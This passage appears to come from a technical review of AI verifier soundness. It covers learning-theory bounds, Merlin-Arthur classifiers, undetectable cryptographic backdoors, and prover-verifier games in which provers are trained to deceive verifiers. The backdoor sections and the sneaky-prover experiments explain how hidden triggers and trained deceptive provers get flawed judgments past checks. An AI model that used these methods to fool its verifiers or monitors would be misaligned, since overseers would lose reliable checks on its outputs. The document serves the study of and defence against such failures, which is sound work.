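The algorithm keeps every candidate that accepts all the examples. It then accepts a new trace only if all the kept candidates accept it. The perfect candidate accepts every correct trace, so the algorithm always keeps it. Because the perfect candidate also rejects every faulty trace, the combined verifier has a soundness error of zero on all problems and against all provers.

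The difficulty is completeness, because any surviving candidate can also block a correct trace. Balcan and colleagues prove that, with confidence 1 − δ, the verifier accepts at least a fraction 1 − η of the correct traces on all but a fraction ε of problems if

m ≥ (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (ηε).

The number of candidates now appears directly instead of through its logarithm. Any subset of the candidates might survive and jointly reject correct traces, so the proof has to allow for 2ᴺ subsets instead of N candidates. With a million candidates, ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and η = 0.1, the formula gives about 727 million examples, compared with 1,686 for low average error.

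A better algorithm cannot remove this growth in general. To show this, Balcan and colleagues divide all possible traces for a single problem into N blocks. Each candidate verifier rejects exactly one block, and the traces in one unknown block are faulty. A correct example shows only that its own block is fine, so after N/4 examples, at least three quarters of the blocks have not appeared. A verifier that accepts half of the correct traces must then accept at least a third of these unseen blocks, so it accepts the faulty block with probability at least 1/3.

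The amount of training data needed falls back to the logarithm of the number of candidates when the set of candidates is "intersection-closed", meaning that for any two candidates, the set also contains the verifier that accepts exactly what both accept. Suppose a proof may use some of 20 axioms, and the training algorithm has to learn which ones are legitimate. There is one candidate for each subset of axioms, giving 2²⁰ candidates again. The algorithm can collect the axioms that appear in correct proofs and reject any proof that uses another.

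In this example, a counting argument bounds the rate of wrongful rejections. Suppose the m training proofs and one new correct proof all come from the same source. Each of the 20 axioms can be unique to at most one proof, so at most 20 of the m + 1 proofs contain an axiom missing from all the others. The new proof is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the verifier wrongly rejects it with probability at most 20/(m + 1), averaged over training samples. With 1,999 training proofs, the bound is 1 percent, and the verifier still accepts no faulty proof.

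All this depends on the set containing a perfect candidate. If every candidate has some flaw, the examples may eliminate all the candidates that would have rejected a particular faulty trace. Balcan and colleagues extend their theorems for the two weaker goals to sets without a perfect candidate, but they don't extend this one. For a neural network, nobody knows whether any setting of the weights checks mathematical reasoning perfectly.

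### A budget of soundness mistakes

A sequel, *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), drops the fixed source. Problems and traces arrive in an arbitrary order, and a prover may choose each one after studying all the verifier's earlier rulings. For each trace, the verifier names the first faulty step or accepts the whole trace. An expert then reveals the correct ruling, and the verifier learns from it. Accepting a faulty step is a soundness mistake, and rejecting a correct one is a completeness mistake. The paper again assumes that one of the N candidate verifiers is perfect.

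If both kinds of mistake count equally, the verifier can follow the majority of the surviving candidates. Each mistake then eliminates at least half of them, so the verifier makes at most log₂ N mistakes, or about 20 for a million candidates. If the verifier may never make a soundness mistake, it has to reject whenever any surviving candidate rejects. A mistake may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case the verifier makes N − 1 completeness mistakes.

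The gap between these numbers can close suddenly. Suppose exactly one of 1,048,576 possible steps is faulty, and each candidate verifier rejects a different step. A verifier that must avoid every soundness mistake may reject 1,048,575 correct steps before it identifies the faulty one. A verifier that is allowed one soundness mistake can accept every step until it accepts the faulty one. That mistake identifies the faulty step, so the verifier makes only one mistake in total.

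Balcan and colleagues allow the verifier at most k soundness mistakes and ask how few total mistakes it can guarantee. They find the answer through a game in which an opponent presents a step, the verifier rules on it, and the opponent declares the ruling wrong. At least one candidate must agree with all the answers declared so far. The opponent's plan forms a tree that branches on the verifier's rulings. The "soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension" for budget k is the largest m for which some plan forces at least m mistakes on every path with at most k soundness mistakes.

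If this dimension is m, some algorithm makes at most k soundness mistakes and at most m mistakes overall on any sequence. No deterministic algorithm that stays within the budget of k soundness mistakes can guarantee fewer mistakes overall. At each step, the optimal algorithm chooses the ruling that would leave the smaller dimension if it were wrong. A wrong rejection would leave the candidates that accept the step and a budget of k, while a wrong acceptance would leave the candidates that reject it and a budget of k − 1.

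For N candidates, the dimension is at most the largest m for which the binomial sum C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k + 1) does not exceed N. With 2²⁰ candidates, this gives the following limits.

| Soundness mistakes allowed | Upper limit on total mistakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,048,575 |
| 1 | 1,447 |
| 2 | 184 |
| 3 | 71 |
| 19 or more | 20 |

Particular sets of candidates can behave quite differently. For intersection-closed sets such as the axiom example, the limit is about log₂ N even with a budget of zero, so there is no reason to risk a soundness mistake. Balcan and colleagues also describe a set with two independent parts. In one part, an unknown 30 of 100 steps are faulty, and in the other, one of a million steps is faulty (the numbers are illustrative). With a budget of zero, the limit is 1,000,069 mistakes. A budget of one soundness mistake reduces it to 71, where it stays for budgets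 up to 30, and a budget of 31 reduces it to 31.

These limits hold against any prover, including one that retries after every rejection. But they limit the number of mistakes only while an expert keeps correcting the verifier, and the last mistake may come at any time. If developers stop training and freeze the verifier after 10,000 rulings, and it has made fewer mistakes than the limit allows, the theorem does not rule out that a prover can repeat one successful false proof forever. The algorithm is also impractical for large networks, because it recalculates the dimension for the surviving candidates at every step.

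For use after training, Balcan and colleagues prove a guarantee that concerns a particular prover. The prover proposes one step at a time and tries again when the verifier rejects a step, up to a fixed number of attempts. If it runs out of attempts, the system answers "I don't know". On most problems, the prover must have at least a certain chance of proposing a correct next step, as long as the verifier has made no mistakes so far. After enough training on problems from the same source, the probability that the system outputs a faulty trace is at most

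ε × M_s / (M_s + M_c),

where M_s and M_c are the limits on soundness and completeness mistakes. In the two-part example with a budget of one, M_s is 1 and M_c is 70. With ε = 0.01, the system outputs a faulty trace on at most 0.014 percent of problems, provided that the training sample was not an unlucky one.

This result solves the problem with retries for one prover, even one that adapts to rejections, but the prover must be the same in training and in use. If M_s is above zero, a different prover might find faulty steps that the original never proposed. The result is therefore a proved limit on the fool rate for a specified attacker and number of attempts.

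The training also has to include situations that the verifier's own mistakes create, which a fixed collection of expert judgments can miss. Balcan and colleagues construct a prover that behaves normally until the verifier wrongly rejects a correct step, and then often proposes one particular faulty step. A perfect verifier never rejects a correct step, so its conversations with this prover never contain the faulty step. A verifier trained on those conversations can have a far higher rate of soundness errors than one trained on the same number of examples from its own conversations with the prover.

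### When the attacker is weaker than the prover

Experimenters who train a verifier against a deceptive prover can measure how often that prover fools it, but they usually do not know how much better another attacker would do. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) include the attacker's relative strength in a theorem. Anil and colleagues' equilibrium results for prover-verifier games instead assume that training reaches a perfect strategy.

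Wäldchen and colleagues' verifier, Arthur, sorts images into two classes but sees only a small part of each image, which they call a feature. A helpful prover, Merlin, selects a feature that should lead Arthur to the right class, while an adversary, Morgana, selects one that should lead him to the wrong class. Arthur does not know which of them selected the feature and may answer "don't know".

The goal is to certify that Merlin's features contain information about the class. High accuracy alone does not show this, because Merlin and Arthur may have developed a code. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every image contains both sea and sky. Merlin could select the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur would classify every image correctly from features that contain no information about the class. Morgana can exploit this code by selecting the sky in an image of a boat.

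The theorems certify Merlin's average precision. Merlin selects a feature from a random image, and a second image is then drawn at random from all those that contain that feature. The average precision is the probability that the two images belong to the same class. With two balanced classes, a feature that is equally common in both has a precision of 0.5.

The theorem combines four numbers besides class balance, and experimenters can measure two of them on test images. The completeness error ε_c is the share of images on which Merlin fails to lead Arthur to the right class, and ε_s is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur. Each is taken from the class where it is higher. Wäldchen and colleagues call ε_s a soundness error, but it measures Arthur's errors against only one adversary.

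The third number is the relative success rate α, which compares Morgana with Merlin. For each class, consider only the images that contain a feature with which Merlin successfully argues for that class. Then

α = (Morgana's success rate in arguing for the class when it is wrong) / (Merlin's success rate in arguing for the class when it is right),

taking the lower value of the two classes. If α is 1, Morgana exploits Merlin's features as reliably as Merlin uses them. If α is 0.1, Morgana misses most of its opportunities.

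The fourth number is the asymmetric feature correlation κ, which describes the data. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with pictures of fish and fruit. One class has six pictures with a single fish each and one picture with six fruits. The other has six pictures with a single fruit each and one with all six fish. Every fish and fruit appears once in each class, so none indicates the class. Merlin and Arthur can still use fish as a code for one class and fruit for the other, and Morgana can exploit the code only on the two crowded pictures. Here κ is 6, because the fish are all in one picture in one class and spread over six in the other.

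With 99 fish and 99 fruits instead of six of each, ε_c and ε_s both fall to 1 percent even though Morgana plays perfectly, but the precision remains 0.5. So a low fool rate, even against the best possible adversary, is not enough to show that the features are informative.

The theorem puts these numbers together. If B is the ratio of the larger class to the smaller, then

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB)).

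For example, suppose ε_c is 0.05, ε_s is 0.02, κ is 2, and the classes are balanced, so that B = 1. The guarantee then depends only on α.

| Relative success rate α | κε_s/α | Guaranteed precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 0.27 |

The last value guarantees nothing, since even uninformative features have a precision of 0.5. The guarantee drops to that level at an α of about 0.05. Morgana's measured fool rate is 2 percent in all three rows. That rate supports a strong guarantee if Morgana is as good as Merlin at finding the relevant features, and none if Morgana finds them one-fiftieth as often. Since α and κ enter the formula only as κ/α, a tenfold increase in κ lowers the guarantee as much as a tenfold decrease in α.

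Giving Morgana the same algorithm and computing power as Merlin does not guarantee a high α. Wäldchen and colleagues construct a dataset in which images in one class have only k nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed number. Images in the other class are fuller and contain the same k pixels among many others. Merlin can show all the nonzero pixels of a sparse image. To show the same pixels in a full image, Morgana has to find k values that add up to the fixed number, and no efficient general method for doing this is known. Arthur classifies every image correctly and Morgana almost never succeeds, even though the features are uninformative.

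When there are few possible features, Morgana can try them all, and the guarantee no longer needs α, though it still depends on the correlation κ. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of a census dataset with 14 attributes per person. There are 3,432 ways to select seven of them, so a computer can check them all. ε_s then counts every person for whom a misleading selection exists.

### The test on handwritten digits

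Wäldchen and colleagues tested the bound on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digit images. They compared 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, with different combinations of neural networks and optimization algorithms as Merlin and Morgana. Small features recur in several images, so they could estimate the precision directly. For example, one feature that Merlin selected from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all of them 4s.

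The lower bound, calculated assuming that κ and α are moderate constants, stayed below the estimated precision throughout. It was close to the estimate when Merlin could select many pixels and fell sharply for very small selections, partly because Arthur tended to give up on one of the two classes, which raises that class's completeness error. The bound was tightest when Merlin and Morgana used the same method.

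This agrees with the theorem but is a weak test of its assumptions, because if the features are informative, a bound calculated with an overly favorable κ or α can still lie below the true precision. Wäldchen and colleagues measured neither quantity, and they write that they currently cannot confirm that a dataset has a small κ. Their general upper limit on κ is the number of possible features per image. For square cutouts of a fixed size, this is roughly the number of pixels, or 784 for MNIST. With κ = 784 and the error rates from the table, the guaranteed precision would be below 0.01 even at α = 1.

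They do give two reasons for optimism. Merlin and Arthur have to learn a code from training images that also works on new ones, which rules out many intricate codes. They also conjecture that when a dataset has a large κ, it is computationally hard for Merlin to find the features that would exploit it. Neither argument yields a number for the formula.

*Neural Concept Verifier* (Turan, Asadulla and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor system in which the provers select recognizable concepts instead of pixels, so that the method works on larger images. The paper uses the theorem more cautiously. It states that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, so it treats the theorem as a reason to measure Arthur's errors and does not report the bound as an experimental result.

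### What testing cannot rule out

The discussion so far has assumed that the verifier's developers are honest. But a company may buy a verifier or pay another firm to train one. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that a dishonest trainer can deliver a classifier with a hidden flaw that no feasible test will reveal. A verifier that accepts or rejects is a classifier, so the result applies to it.

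Their example is a bank that outsources the training of a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on applications that were not in the training data and finds it accurate. But the trainer has kept a secret key, which makes it possible to take any application and change a few insignificant details, such as the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a backdoor.

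"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two kinds of undetectability. The first concerns black-box testing, in which the tester submits inputs and sees the outputs but cannot look inside the model. Any classifier has a backdoored version for which no efficient tester without the key can find an input where its output differs from the original's. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, one of the most widely accepted assumptions in cryptography.

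Suppose testers attack a verifier that has a backdoor. Without the key, they get the same results as they would from the clean version at any feasible budget, so if the clean version resists their attacks, they will measure a fool rate near zero. But a prover with the key can turn any rejection into an acceptance by slightly changing its submission. If faulty proofs remain faulty after this change, the soundness error is 1. The verifier may still have low average error, because inputs that activate the backdoor practically never occur by chance.

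The second result covers white-box inspection, in which the tester has the training data and the complete model, including its weights. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two training methods, random Fourier features and a method for a simple type of neural network with a single hidden layer. The dishonest trainer runs the prescribed method on the prescribed data and manipulates only the random numbers the method uses. No efficient test can then distinguish the resulting model from an honestly trained one.

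White-box undetectability needs stronger assumptions. For random Fourier features, it depends on certain lattice problems being hard. For the simple neural network, it depends on the difficulty of finding a hidden pattern in random data, as in the "planted clique" problem of finding a group of fully connected points hidden in a random network. If someone found fast algorithms for these problems, defenders might be able to detect the backdoors.

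Suppose a training method always produces classifiers that small changes to the input cannot fool, but allows an undetectable backdoor. The theorem then implies that there is another classifier that a small change can fool on every input, and that no efficient test can tell the two apart. An efficient procedure that examines only the finished classifier therefore cannot reliably certify the good one and reject the bad one.

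The result does not imply that honestly trained verifiers contain backdoors, or that one could hide a backdoor from white-box inspection in every kind of model. The white-box proofs do not cover the large language models now used as judges. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that this kind of secrecy cannot arise if the attacker acts only through the labels of poisoned training examples.

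A buyer who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to prevent or disable one. Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box backdoors can survive some further training, so it is not a reliable remedy. Adding random noise to each input can disable a backdoor, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the input are. The buyer can also supply the random numbers used in training and demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the agreed method correctly. Such proofs require much more computation than training, and they help only if the buyer can specify the method in advance rather than relying on the trainer to choose it.

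## Experiments in which provers are trained to deceive the verifier

Developers can look for flaws in a verifier by training a prover to exploit them. In a prover-verifier game, the prover learns to get its claims accepted while the verifier learns to judge them correctly. Theorists have proved that the verifier is sound at one kind of equilibrium of this game. Nobody has shown that trained networks of useful size reached such an equilibrium, so the experiments measure how particular trained provers performed against the verifier.

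### What an equilibrium would guarantee

In the game that Anil and colleagues define, each claim is a yes-or-no question about an input, such as whether the plus sign in an image is blue. The prover sees the input and sends a message, and the verifier then states a probability that the answer is yes. Training tries to reduce a loss for each side:

verifier's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to the correct answer)

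prover's loss = −log(probability that the verifier gives to "yes")

The prover can reduce both its own loss and the verifier's by sending a good proof when the correct answer is yes, but when the correct answer is no, it can reduce its own loss only by deceiving the verifier.

The outcome depends on who commits to a strategy first. Suppose the verifier chooses its rule in anticipation of the prover's best reply, the prover then adopts that reply, and the inputs arrive last. Game theorists call a stable outcome of this game a Stackelberg equilibrium, with the verifier as leader. Anil and colleagues prove that these equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols.

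The proof assumes that the verifier has at least one perfect rule available. With that rule, the verifier's loss is zero, because the prover can prove every true claim and no message gets a false one accepted. If the verifier instead commits to a rule that some message can fool on some input, the prover's best reply includes that message, so the verifier's loss is above zero. The perfect rule would give a lower loss, so the flawed rule cannot be part of an equilibrium.

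Other orders of play don't give this guarantee. If the prover commits first, the verifier can learn to interpret any informative message, including one that reveals that a claim is false, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. If both sides choose at the same time, the stable outcomes are Nash equilibria, in which neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. Every sound protocol is a Nash equilibrium, but so is the outcome in which the verifier ignores the prover and the prover sends nothing useful.

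Kirchner and colleagues extend the theorem from yes-or-no questions to written solutions. Their prover is rewarded for getting high verifier scores on correct solutions in its helpful role and on incorrect solutions in its "sneaky" role. A solution that fits the role must always earn more than one that does not, and among solutions that fit, a higher score must earn more. If a prover can be any function from problems to solutions, the verifier-led equilibria again correspond to complete and sound protocols.

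*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proves a similar theorem for a game that separates solving a problem from explaining the solution. A solver, trained first and then frozen, produces an answer. A "faithful translator" rewrites the solution so the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer even if it is wrong. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer and argues for a different one.

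These theorems cover every possible solution. Kirchner and colleagues define soundness more narrowly, considering only provers from one model family. Their definition covers every solution only if that family contains every function. If it contains only real language models, a verifier can meet the definition and still accept a false proof that none of those models would write.

### Why training may not reach the equilibrium

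The hardest premise to satisfy is that the prover always finds its best reply. A flaw raises the verifier's loss only if the prover exploits it. The verifier in the earlier example accepts one false proof in a million. If the prover never finds that proof, the verifier has the same loss as a perfect verifier, so training does not correct the flaw.

Training the verifier also requires calculating how the prover's best reply would change if the verifier's rule changed. Anil and colleagues consider this too much computation for neural networks. They search for a Nash equilibrium by updating the two networks in turn, then test whether the resulting verifier withstands a stronger prover. Kirchner and colleagues write that they have no formal guarantee of finding a Stackelberg equilibrium efficiently. They aim for an approximate local equilibrium, where small changes to either network bring little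 improvement. A larger change to the prover might still fool the verifier.

The theorem of Anil and colleagues also requires a perfect rule to be available. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) prove in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that when the theorem's restrictions are relaxed, there are games in which an equilibrium is neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid proof system.

An invented example shows one way an average loss can rank the wrong verifier first. Suppose developers must choose between two verifiers that accept every true claim. A prover can fool the first with probability 0.3 on any false claim. It can fool the second with probability 0.99 on one kind of claim that makes up 1 percent of false claims, and never on the rest. The average loss on false claims is about 0.36 for the first verifier and 0.05 for the second. The second therefore does better in the game, although its soundness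 error is 0.99 and the first verifier's, at 0.3, is within the textbook limit of 1/3.

Hammond and Adam-Day replace the averages with worst cases. Let W₁ be the verifier's highest probability of error on any true claim, and W₀ its highest on any false claim. In their game, which allows several rounds of messages, the verifier minimizes W₁ + W₀ and the prover minimizes W₁ − W₀. They prove that the approximate equilibria led by the verifier correspond exactly to valid proof systems.

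This repairs the theorem, but it requires finding the worst case among all possible inputs. Hammond and Adam-Day show that a large enough random sample can stand in for all inputs under certain conditions, for example when the verifier's error probability changes only gradually between similar inputs. Code is unlikely to meet this condition. In their dataset, they created incorrect programs by having a language model insert a subtle bug into a correct one, and the median change was seven characters. A verifier that overlooks the change is right about the original program and wrong about the altered one, even though the two are almost identical.

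They also propose adding an adversary that searches for the inputs on which the verifier does worst. The theorem then requires this adversary to find the worst input, much as the earlier theorems require the prover to find its best reply.

### Attacking a frozen verifier

High accuracy during training can be misleading, because the verifier may have learned to recognize its opponent by a giveaway feature, which Anil and colleagues call a "tell", instead of checking the proof. To test for this, they freeze the verifier and attack it in two ways. The first attack trains the prover for 500 more steps. The second starts from the prover's message for each input and adjusts that message directly, for up to 300 steps, to raise the verifier's score. Both attacks have full access to the verifier's weights and use its gradients.

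They ran this test on two small tasks. In the first, the input is a single bit, and the prover sends one of 16 tokens to convince the verifier that the bit is 1. One token is available only when the bit is 1, so a verifier that accepts only this token is perfect. The trained verifier withstood both attacks. They could also have determined its soundness without any attack by listing its verdicts on all 16 tokens.

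In the second task, each image is a 10 × 10 grid of red and blue pixels containing one plus sign, and the prover argues that the plus is blue. The verifier can look at only parts of the image, and the prover tells it where to look. Anil and colleagues compared a verifier trained in the game with one trained alongside a fully cooperative prover.

| Attack on the frozen verifier in the image task | Reported precision, trained in the game | Reported precision, trained cooperatively |
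|---|---|---|
| Retrained prover | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Directly optimized messages | 0.99 | 0.0 |

The numbers reported as precision fit the definition of specificity, the share of false claims that the verifier rejects, and the captions also use that word. The zeros cannot be precision in the usual sense, the share of accepted claims that are true, because both verifiers accepted all true claims. If the numbers are specificity, the cooperatively trained verifier had a fool rate of 100 percent, and the one trained in the game had a rate of about 1 percent against optimized messages.

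The comparison shows that a verifier trained only with a cooperative prover can be useless against deception. A typical training run would give a less favorable figure than the 1 percent, because the verifier's performance fluctuated throughout training and Anil and colleagues report the best checkpoint from the best of four runs. They chose that checkpoint by its resistance to optimized messages, the same attack that produced the 0.99.

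The message attack is also a local search, so it can stop at a message that no small change improves, even when a very different message would succeed. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier might accept incorrect proofs that are hard to find. A more thorough search looks feasible for this verifier, because the message only positions four viewing windows and a linear classifier adds up the evidence from them. A tester could therefore try a fine grid of positions for each window separately and come close to the highest score any message can achieve on a given image.

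### Steps needed to find an exploit

Kirchner and colleagues applied the game to language models from the GPT-4 family. In each round, they trained a new verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the provers of all earlier rounds. They then trained a prover against that verifier in both roles. The verifier and the prover learned from separate halves of the training problems.

The helpful and sneaky provers were the same network with different instructions, which might have held the sneaky one back. To test the verifiers without this handicap, Kirchner and colleagues trained separate attackers that had only the sneaky role or no role at all. They used three reward rules:

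| Reward rule | What earns the attacker a high reward | When the attack counts as successful |
|---|---|---|
| Signed relative convincingness | An incorrect solution that scores above the attacker's average for that problem | 95% of solutions are incorrect, and the incorrect ones score as high on average as the helpful prover's correct ones |
| Correctness-gated convincingness | An incorrect solution with a high score | Same as above |
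| Score only | Any solution with a high score | Fewer than 20% of solutions are correct |

The third rule trains the attacker to get a high score without requiring its answers to be wrong. If most of its answers become wrong anyway, some other property of the answers raises the verifier's score more than correctness does.

The attackers generally needed more training steps to beat verifiers from later rounds, and larger verifiers were harder to beat. Kirchner and colleagues measure a verifier's size by its pretraining computation relative to the prover's. At a relative size of 1/100, none of the attacks succeeded within 8,000 steps against any verifier after round 0. At 1/1000, the first and third attacks kept succeeding until round 4.

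If an attacker succeeds after 3,000 steps, that is an upper limit on the number of steps needed to break the verifier, and a better attacker might need fewer. An attack that fails after 8,000 steps doesn't establish an upper limit.

The success criterion is also hard for the attacker to meet because it uses average scores, so "no exploit found" is compatible with a substantial fool rate. Suppose the helpful prover's correct solutions score 2 on average, and a sneaky prover writes only incorrect solutions, of which 10 percent score 3 and the rest −1. The sneaky prover's average is −0.6, so the attack counts as a failure. But 10 percent of its solutions score higher than a typical correct one, and a user who sets the cutoff at 2 would accept them.

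Some of the increase in robustness may also reflect the choice of settings. Each verifier's training data mixed solutions from earlier rounds in a certain ratio. Kirchner and colleagues chose this ratio by checking whether robustness increased over the rounds for verifiers of relative size 1/1000, then used it for other sizes. This choice affects the result at 1/100 less.

Kirchner and colleagues also found evidence of the "tell" problem. They trained a very small network to distinguish helpful from sneaky solutions. With the first reward rule, its accuracy was almost perfect at the end of the first round but little better than chance in the last. With the correctness-gated rule, the two kinds of solution remained easy to distinguish throughout, and the number of steps to an exploit did not rise consistently. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier had learned to recognize the sneaky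 prover's style. If so, an attacker that writes in a different style would fool it easily.

Kirchner and colleagues trained verifiers against score-only provers. Over the rounds, the verifiers became harder for such provers to exploit, but they only sometimes became more robust to the other two attacks.

The relation between size and robustness may not hold at the extremes. Training became unstable when the verifier was 1/10,000 the size of the prover. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the smallest verifier may be unable to check the solutions, and that a prover the same size as the verifier can more easily predict the verifier's mistakes. They cannot rule out that other training settings would have worked better.

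They describe their attacks as "far from complete" and see no simple way to test a verifier against every sneaky prover in the model family. They use the results to rank verifiers, which seems reasonable because a verifier that withstands three different attacks for longer than another is probably harder to fool, at least for attackers who train a prover in a similar way.

### Looking beyond the average

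Hammond and Adam-Day compared several protocols on the task of deciding whether a Python program meets its specification. GPT-4o was the prover and the smaller GPT-4o-mini was the verifier. Over eight rounds, they retrained both models on transcripts from earlier rounds and tested them on new problems. The protocols included Anil and colleagues' single-message game, debate between two provers, and Hammond and Adam-Day's own protocols, in which the verifier questions one prover or two separate ones.

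Every protocol improved accuracy over a verifier trained alone, and the paper's own two protocols improved it most, by around 11 percent. Accuracy is an average and can hide concentrated failures, so the paper also counts the test items that the verifier got wrong in all ten runs. Most protocols did better than the lone verifier on this measure, and the version with two separate provers did best.

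This measure reliably detects only errors that are nearly certain. If the verifier errs on an item with probability 0.9 in each run, the chance of ten errors in ten runs is about 35 percent. If it does no better than a coin toss, the chance is about 0.1 percent, so the measure would almost always miss the item. The measure also counts wrong rejections together with wrong acceptances. The provers had trained with the verifier, so the result is weak evidence of how a new attacker would do.

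The ranking of the protocols depended on how the models were trained, so the experiment doesn't show that one protocol is inherently sounder than another. The verifiers in debate and those trained alone learned to reject too often, because their training data included only transcripts that ended in a correct verdict. Hammond and Adam-Day corrected this by replacing some of the verifier's verdicts with the true answer. All protocols then had fewer items with ten errors, and debate did particularly well.

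In a simpler experiment, small networks had to decide whether two graphs were the same apart from the labels of their points. Only the protocol in which the verifier questions a single prover led to near-perfect verdicts. The verifier can pick a point in one graph and ask the prover for the matching point in the other. The single-message game doesn't allow such questions, and Hammond and Adam-Day think this strategy is harder to learn with two provers. They state that their current methods should not be taken as a guarantee of safety.

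Zhang and colleagues did not train the prover in their deception tests, in which the verifier accepted 12 and 18 of 198 wrong answers. Both versions of the prover were given the correct answer and told to defend a wrong one. The second version was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defense. The verifier was not told about these instructions, and each exchange was limited to 12 rounds.

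The two versions mostly succeeded on different questions. Zhang and colleagues compared them with an exact paired test, which uses only the questions where the outcomes differed, and obtained a p-value of 0.307. Given totals of 12 and 18, this value is possible only if both versions succeeded on 3 questions, the first alone on 9 and the second alone on 15. At least one version therefore succeeded on 27 of the 198 questions, or 13.6 percent. An attacker who could try both versions would have reached this higher fool rate with no training and only two attempts per question.

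The rates do not estimate the limit in the theorem of Zhang and colleagues, because the tests covered only two strategies and the verifier did not follow the theorem's procedure. The theorem requires prescribed checks with a known chance of exposing a false claim, and a score that must reach a threshold. In the tests, the verifier chose its own questions and used its own judgment about when to accept.

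Four exchanges ended because the prover repeatedly failed to reply in the required format, and Zhang and colleagues counted these as rejections. This hardly affects the totals, but it treats the prover's formatting failures as successes for the verifier.

### When the deceiver fails to learn

The same problem can affect a whole experiment. Suppose acceptable false proofs exist for a share g of the test problems, and the attacker finds one on a share h of those. If the verifier is deterministic and the attacker submits one proof per problem, then

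fool rate = g × h.

A fool rate of 2 percent could mean that the verifier has flaws on 2 percent of problems and the attacker found them all, or that it has flaws on every problem and the attacker found one in fifty. An attacker that learns nothing makes h small, so the verifier appears robust.

Kim and Lee ran into this ambiguity when they reproduced the method of Kirchner and colleagues for comparison. They used Llama-2-7b-chat, which has 7 billion parameters, for the provers and a model with 1.5 billion parameters for the verifiers. They stopped training in round 4 because the sneaky prover had not reached the helpful prover's average score after eight passes through the training data.

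The verifier may have become robust by then, or the sneaky prover may have been too weak. Kim and Lee trained the provers with a method that changes the network only in restricted ways, and the helpful prover solved only 22.3 percent of the test problems. Attacking the final verifier with a stronger model might have distinguished the two explanations, but they didn't try this.

In Kim and Lee's own game, which has a separate solver and translator, the sneaky translator needed more steps to find convincing false solutions in the second round than in the first. This is the same kind of evidence that Kirchner and colleagues report, but Kim and Lee ran two rounds and did not train separate attackers. They report no fool rate. Their main result is about accuracy. The faithful translator's answers were correct 56.9 percent of the time, compared with 57.0 percent for the solver alone. Separating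 the roles therefore avoided the loss of accuracy they found in the original game, but the experiment provides little evidence about soundness.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report an experiment in which the prover barely changed at all. They tested prover-estimator debate, a protocol that Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed in 2025. It addresses a weakness of ordinary debate, in which a dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts and hide the error where nobody can find it with reasonable effort. The protocol works as follows:

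1. The prover splits its claim into simpler subclaims.
2. The estimator, a trusted model, gives each subclaim a probability of being true.
3. The prover picks the subclaim on which it believes the estimator is most mistaken, and this becomes the next claim to split.
4. When a claim is simple enough, a trusted judge decides whether it is true, and the rewards depend on the result.

In Guan and Hou's summary of the theory, a prover should expect a positive reward for arguing correctly and a negative reward for making false claims. The guarantee for false claims requires the estimator to be well calibrated. For example, about 70 percent of the subclaims it rates at 0.7 should be true. The theory also assumes that the estimator plays a best response to the prover's strategy, and that small errors in the probabilities of subclaims do not greatly affect the main claim.

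Guan and Hou trained the two models, mainly 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. They used larger commercial models as the trusted judge. They trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities in each of up to 100 iterations, and updated the prover every fifth iteration, so the prover received about 20 updates at most.

The estimator's errors fluctuated without steady improvement, and its accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and a measure of how far its behavior had moved from the original model barely changed. Guan and Hou conclude that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear learning either.

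Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the incentives in the theory and the way language models learn, and argue that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their results do show that rewarding the behavior a theorem requires may not produce it. But the evidence for a structural obstacle is weak. They list small models, limited computation, shallow debates and a lack of direct training in splitting claims among the likely causes. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support. The prover received so few updates that its behavior is little evidence of what a well-trained one would do.

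The theory predicts a negative reward for a dishonest prover facing a calibrated estimator, but an incompetent prover can earn one too, whatever the estimator's quality. The negative rewards alone therefore don't show that the protocol defeated deception, and Guan and Hou avoid implying that they do by also reporting how little the prover changed. They did not test hidden errors, the problem that the protocol is meant to solve, and recommend doing so only once both models learn reliably.

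The small models also make the other experiments harder to interpret. A weak prover lowers the fool rate because it finds fewer flaws, while a weak verifier raises it because it has more flaws to find. A low fool rate between two small models therefore may not hold for two large ones. Kirchner and colleagues' results suggest that the gap between the models matters, as well as the size of each.

The tasks also differ from the intended use. Grade-school math problems have known answers and fairly standard solutions, and a verifier may be able to solve many of them itself. Developers most need verifiers for problems the verifier could not solve alone, where it must rely more on the prover's argument.

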